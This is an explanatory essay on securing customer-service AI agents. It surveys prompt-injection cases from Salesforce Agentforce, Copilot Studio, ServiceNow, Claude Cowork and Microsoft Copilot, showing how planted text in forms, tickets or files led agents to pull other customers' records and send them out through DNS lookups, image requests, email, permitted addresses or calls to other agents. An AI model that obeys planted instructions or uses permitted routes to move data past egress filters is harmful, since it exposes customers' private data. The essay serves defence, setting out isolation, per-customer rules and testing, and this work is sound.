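In September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, an attack that again began with a form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* explains that the attack bypassed the trusted list through DNS, the system that translates site names into numerical addresses. A computer normally looks up a site's name before opening a page, and that lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive data hidden in the name even if the page never opens.

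| Attack | How the data left | What Salesforce changed |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | An image request to an expired domain | Recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses |
| PipeLeak, April 2026 | An email | Made human approval the default for email actions |
| SalesBleed, September 2026 | A DNS lookup | Closed the gap in its address filter |

All three were demonstrations, though Salesforce declined to tell journalists whether anyone had exploited ForcedLeak. Each fix blocked the route the researchers had used to get data out. None of the fixes stopped an agent from reading a stranger's text while it had access to other customers' records, so the next researcher only had to find another route.

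Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, was a similar problem in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. An agent connected to a SharePoint form treated text in the form's comment field as instructions, looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and emailed them out. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an official record from January, confirms the flaw. Capsule published its account about three months later.

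Reports differ on how well the fix worked. Claw Times says it did not fully prevent data theft. CSO Online says Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the attack but the data was still stolen, though it does not say this happened after the fix. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* describes both companies' flaws as resolved. Claw Times may have misunderstood a test of the unpatched version.

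Human approval has a further weakness in customer service. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 the company began requiring confirmation for standard actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. If the customer in the chat gives the confirmation, the requirement protects an honest customer from planted text but doesn't stop a dishonest one, who will confirm the action.

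An isolated design would give the agent that processes a form entry access to that entry only. The agent could still write a misleading summary, but it would have no other customer's details to send. A commenter in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), an online discussion of the General Analysis demonstration, proposed dividing the work on tickets much as CaMeL does. One model would read the tickets, another would query the database, and ordinary code would sit between them.

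### Agents that can ask other agents

An agent with little access may be able to get around its limits by calling another agent that has more. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested this in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle support tickets. He added an instruction to one ticket to retrieve sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read it had a simple job, such as sorting tickets into categories, but it followed the instruction by calling other agents, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email.

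This was also a demonstration. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello wants it to be off unless a customer turns it on.

To find out what such an agent can read, a deployer has to include every agent it can call, and every agent that those can call in turn:

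reach(A) = own access(A) ∪ reach(B) ∪ reach(C) …

The symbol ∪ means everything in either set. Suppose the furniture shop's public agent can read one customer's orders and can pass questions to a warehouse agent, which can pass them to the staff's agent. The staff's agent can read all 50,000 customers' records. The public agent's reach then includes all 50,000 customers, although its own database account still gives it access to only one customer's orders.

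Costello thinks only human approval would fully solve the problem, but admits this would undercut the automation. For customer records, the shop's software could instead send the verified customer number with every request, and the staff's agent could look up data only under that number. An agent working for customer 4182 would then get only that customer's orders, however many other agents it called. ServiceNow's customers would need a different safeguard for tickets from people who never log in, such as treating the request as coming from someone with no access rights.

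Agents can also pass an attacker's instructions to each other, as they did in the CaMeL tests. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a helper's report more than a web page, because the report comes from inside the company's system.

### Permitted addresses as exits

Egress control normally uses a proxy that checks each outgoing request against a list of permitted addresses. Anthropic used such a proxy for Claude Cowork, and the list had to include Anthropic's own address because the product must contact the model to work.

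An outsider reported to Anthropic how someone could exploit this. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address, and Anthropic comments that "the sandbox worked perfectly".

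A web address often leads to a service with many functions, and putting the address on a permitted list allows all of them. At Anthropic's address, one function returns the model's answers and another stores files for whichever customer's key comes with the request. Anthropic now thinks of a permitted address as a "capability grant", because it allows everything that anyone can do there, including with their own account.

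Suppose the furniture shop permits its agent's software to contact the courier, to find out where a van is. The courier's service also lets customers add notes to parcels, and the attacker has booked a parcel himself:

| Request | With a list of addresses | With rules for function and account |
|---|---|---|
| Get the status of customer 4182's parcel | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write customer 4182's address in a note on the attacker's parcel | Allowed | Blocked |
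| Upload a file to the attacker's account with the courier | Allowed | Blocked |
| Open a page on an unknown site | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic's fix resembles the right-hand column. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the token issued for that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. Any shop whose agent uses a hosted model needs a similar rule, because its list of allowed addresses must include the model supplier's.

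Microsoft's assistants have leaked data through permitted addresses more than once. According to Zenity, the EchoLeak attack of 2025 got its image request past Copilot's restrictions by using a trusted Microsoft domain. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that could steal emails, login codes and private files after the victim clicked one link. SoylentNews explains that Copilot could not load images from most outside sites but could contact Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The attack sent the stolen data to Bing, which relayed it to the attacker.

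SearchLeak also depended on timing. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned Copilot's output into plain text so that the browser would not load images in it, but the safeguard started only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the text as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Varonis published it.

An agent can leak a user's data to outsiders even by emailing that user. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its user without asking for approval. The email could contain an image from an outside server, and opening the email sent the data to that server. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim.

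A public agent needs to send data to far fewer places than an office assistant does. The furniture shop's chat window could block any images that the model inserts, and its software could add links from a fixed set of the shop's own pages. The remaining destinations would be the database, the model supplier, the courier and the mail service. Someone at the shop should check this list regularly, because a destination can become unsafe after it is approved, as presumably happened with Salesforce's expired domain.

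### Transcripts, logs and memory

Deployers who isolate the main database can forget that the agent's saved conversations form a second one. A shop may store every conversation, along with the results of the agent's lookups, to investigate complaints and faults. If 4,000 customers a day ask about an order and the shop keeps transcripts for 90 days, it will hold 360,000 of these conversations.

Unlike the shop's six-column copy of current orders, the transcripts also include old orders and anything customers typed, such as a new address or the reason someone was in hospital. No row-level rule protects the transcripts unless the shop writes one. Anyone who gets into the transcript store can read all of it without tricking the model. Eurostar's server accepted invented conversation identifiers, which could expose other people's chats if the server also returned stored messages.

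Security advice tends to enlarge this store. Supabase tells developers to log every query an agent makes, and Pomerium recommends keeping central records of agents' activity. Isolation can also make logs more important. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork kept out the software that companies use to monitor their computers for intruders. The company now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

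Logs may also fail to reveal a theft. Anthropic explains that if an agent follows a planted instruction to send data out, the log shows only a successful, permitted request. The furniture shop could therefore record less text and more facts about each lookup: the time, the verified customer number, the order number and whether the lookup succeeded. An employee could still see that one customer had asked about forty different orders, but a thief who stole the log would not get anyone's address.

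An agent's memory needs the same care. Anthropic warns that if a planted instruction gets into memory, the software will reload it at the start of every session. The shop can store each customer's notes under his verified number and load only those notes into his chats. Customer 977's details then never enter customer 4182's context, and a dishonest customer can corrupt only his own notes. The public agent should have no access to transcripts. An internal agent that summarises them for the staff is reading strangers' text, so it needs the same limits as one that processes web forms.

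Attackers can also target the keys a chat system holds. On 27 August 2025, Salesforce disconnected Drift, a chat app made by Salesloft, after identifying a security incident. The next day it cut off all of Salesloft's apps as a precaution. Salesforce says the problem did not come from a flaw in its core platform, but it does not say in its notices what anyone took or how. Unlike the other cases, this was a live incident. It shows why a deployer has to count its chat supplier among the parties with access, since a thief with the supplier's key to the customer database could get in without using the agent.

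### Misapplied limits

Defenders of isolation can fairly reply that in most of these cases the deployer never applied it. General Analysis imagined a developer who used a credential exempt from the database's rules. Tenable's agent could fetch any customer's booking. The Agentforce and Copilot Studio agents read strangers' text while they had access to other people's records, and Costello's sorting agent could use other agents' access. None of these attacks broke a database rule that applied to the agent. In the Claude Cowork and SearchLeak cases, the designers had limited where data could go, but the data left by a permitted route.

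The reply is less reassuring to someone choosing a safeguard for a real company, because a measure may protect poorly on average if ordinary deployers often get it wrong, even if skilled engineers rarely do. Tenable stresses that any employee can build an agent in Copilot Studio, and Help Net Security cites a Microsoft estimate that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with tools that require little or no programming. Defaults matter a great deal for these builders. ServiceNow leaves communication between agents on by default, and Salesforce made approval of emails standard only after a researcher showed how to misuse them.

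A small share of mistakes can account for almost all the harm. On the earlier assumption of a 5% chance of getting past the model, a shop with full access would lose 2,500 customers' records per attacker on average, and a shop with a working per-customer rule would lose 0.05. If one shop in ten sets up the rule but connects its agent with an exempt credential, the average is:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 2,500 ≈ 250

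That is a tenth of the loss without the rule, but 5,000 times the loss if every shop had applied it correctly. Nobody has published the true share of misconfigured agents. We can't estimate it from the known cases, because researchers look for weak agents and seldom write about the ones they got nothing from. Eurostar's chatbot is an exception, but the researchers published that case because they had found other flaws.

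A deployer can find many mistakes in access limits before an attacker does, which is an advantage over mistakes by a model. The furniture shop can connect to its database with the agent's real credential, attach customer 4182's number and request customer 977's orders. If the setup is correct, the request returns nothing, and that result holds until someone changes the setup. The shop can repeat the test automatically every night to catch such changes. The same test with the agent's credential would have exposed the fault in the Supabase scenario, and asking Tenable's agent for a stranger's reservation would have exposed the fault there.

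Such tests work less well for the routes by which data can leave, because someone has to think of a route before testing it. Anthropic's experience suggests checking custom-built software first. The widely used software that isolates the company's products from the rest of the computer has been dependable, but Anthropic's own engineers wrote the proxy that let the files out.
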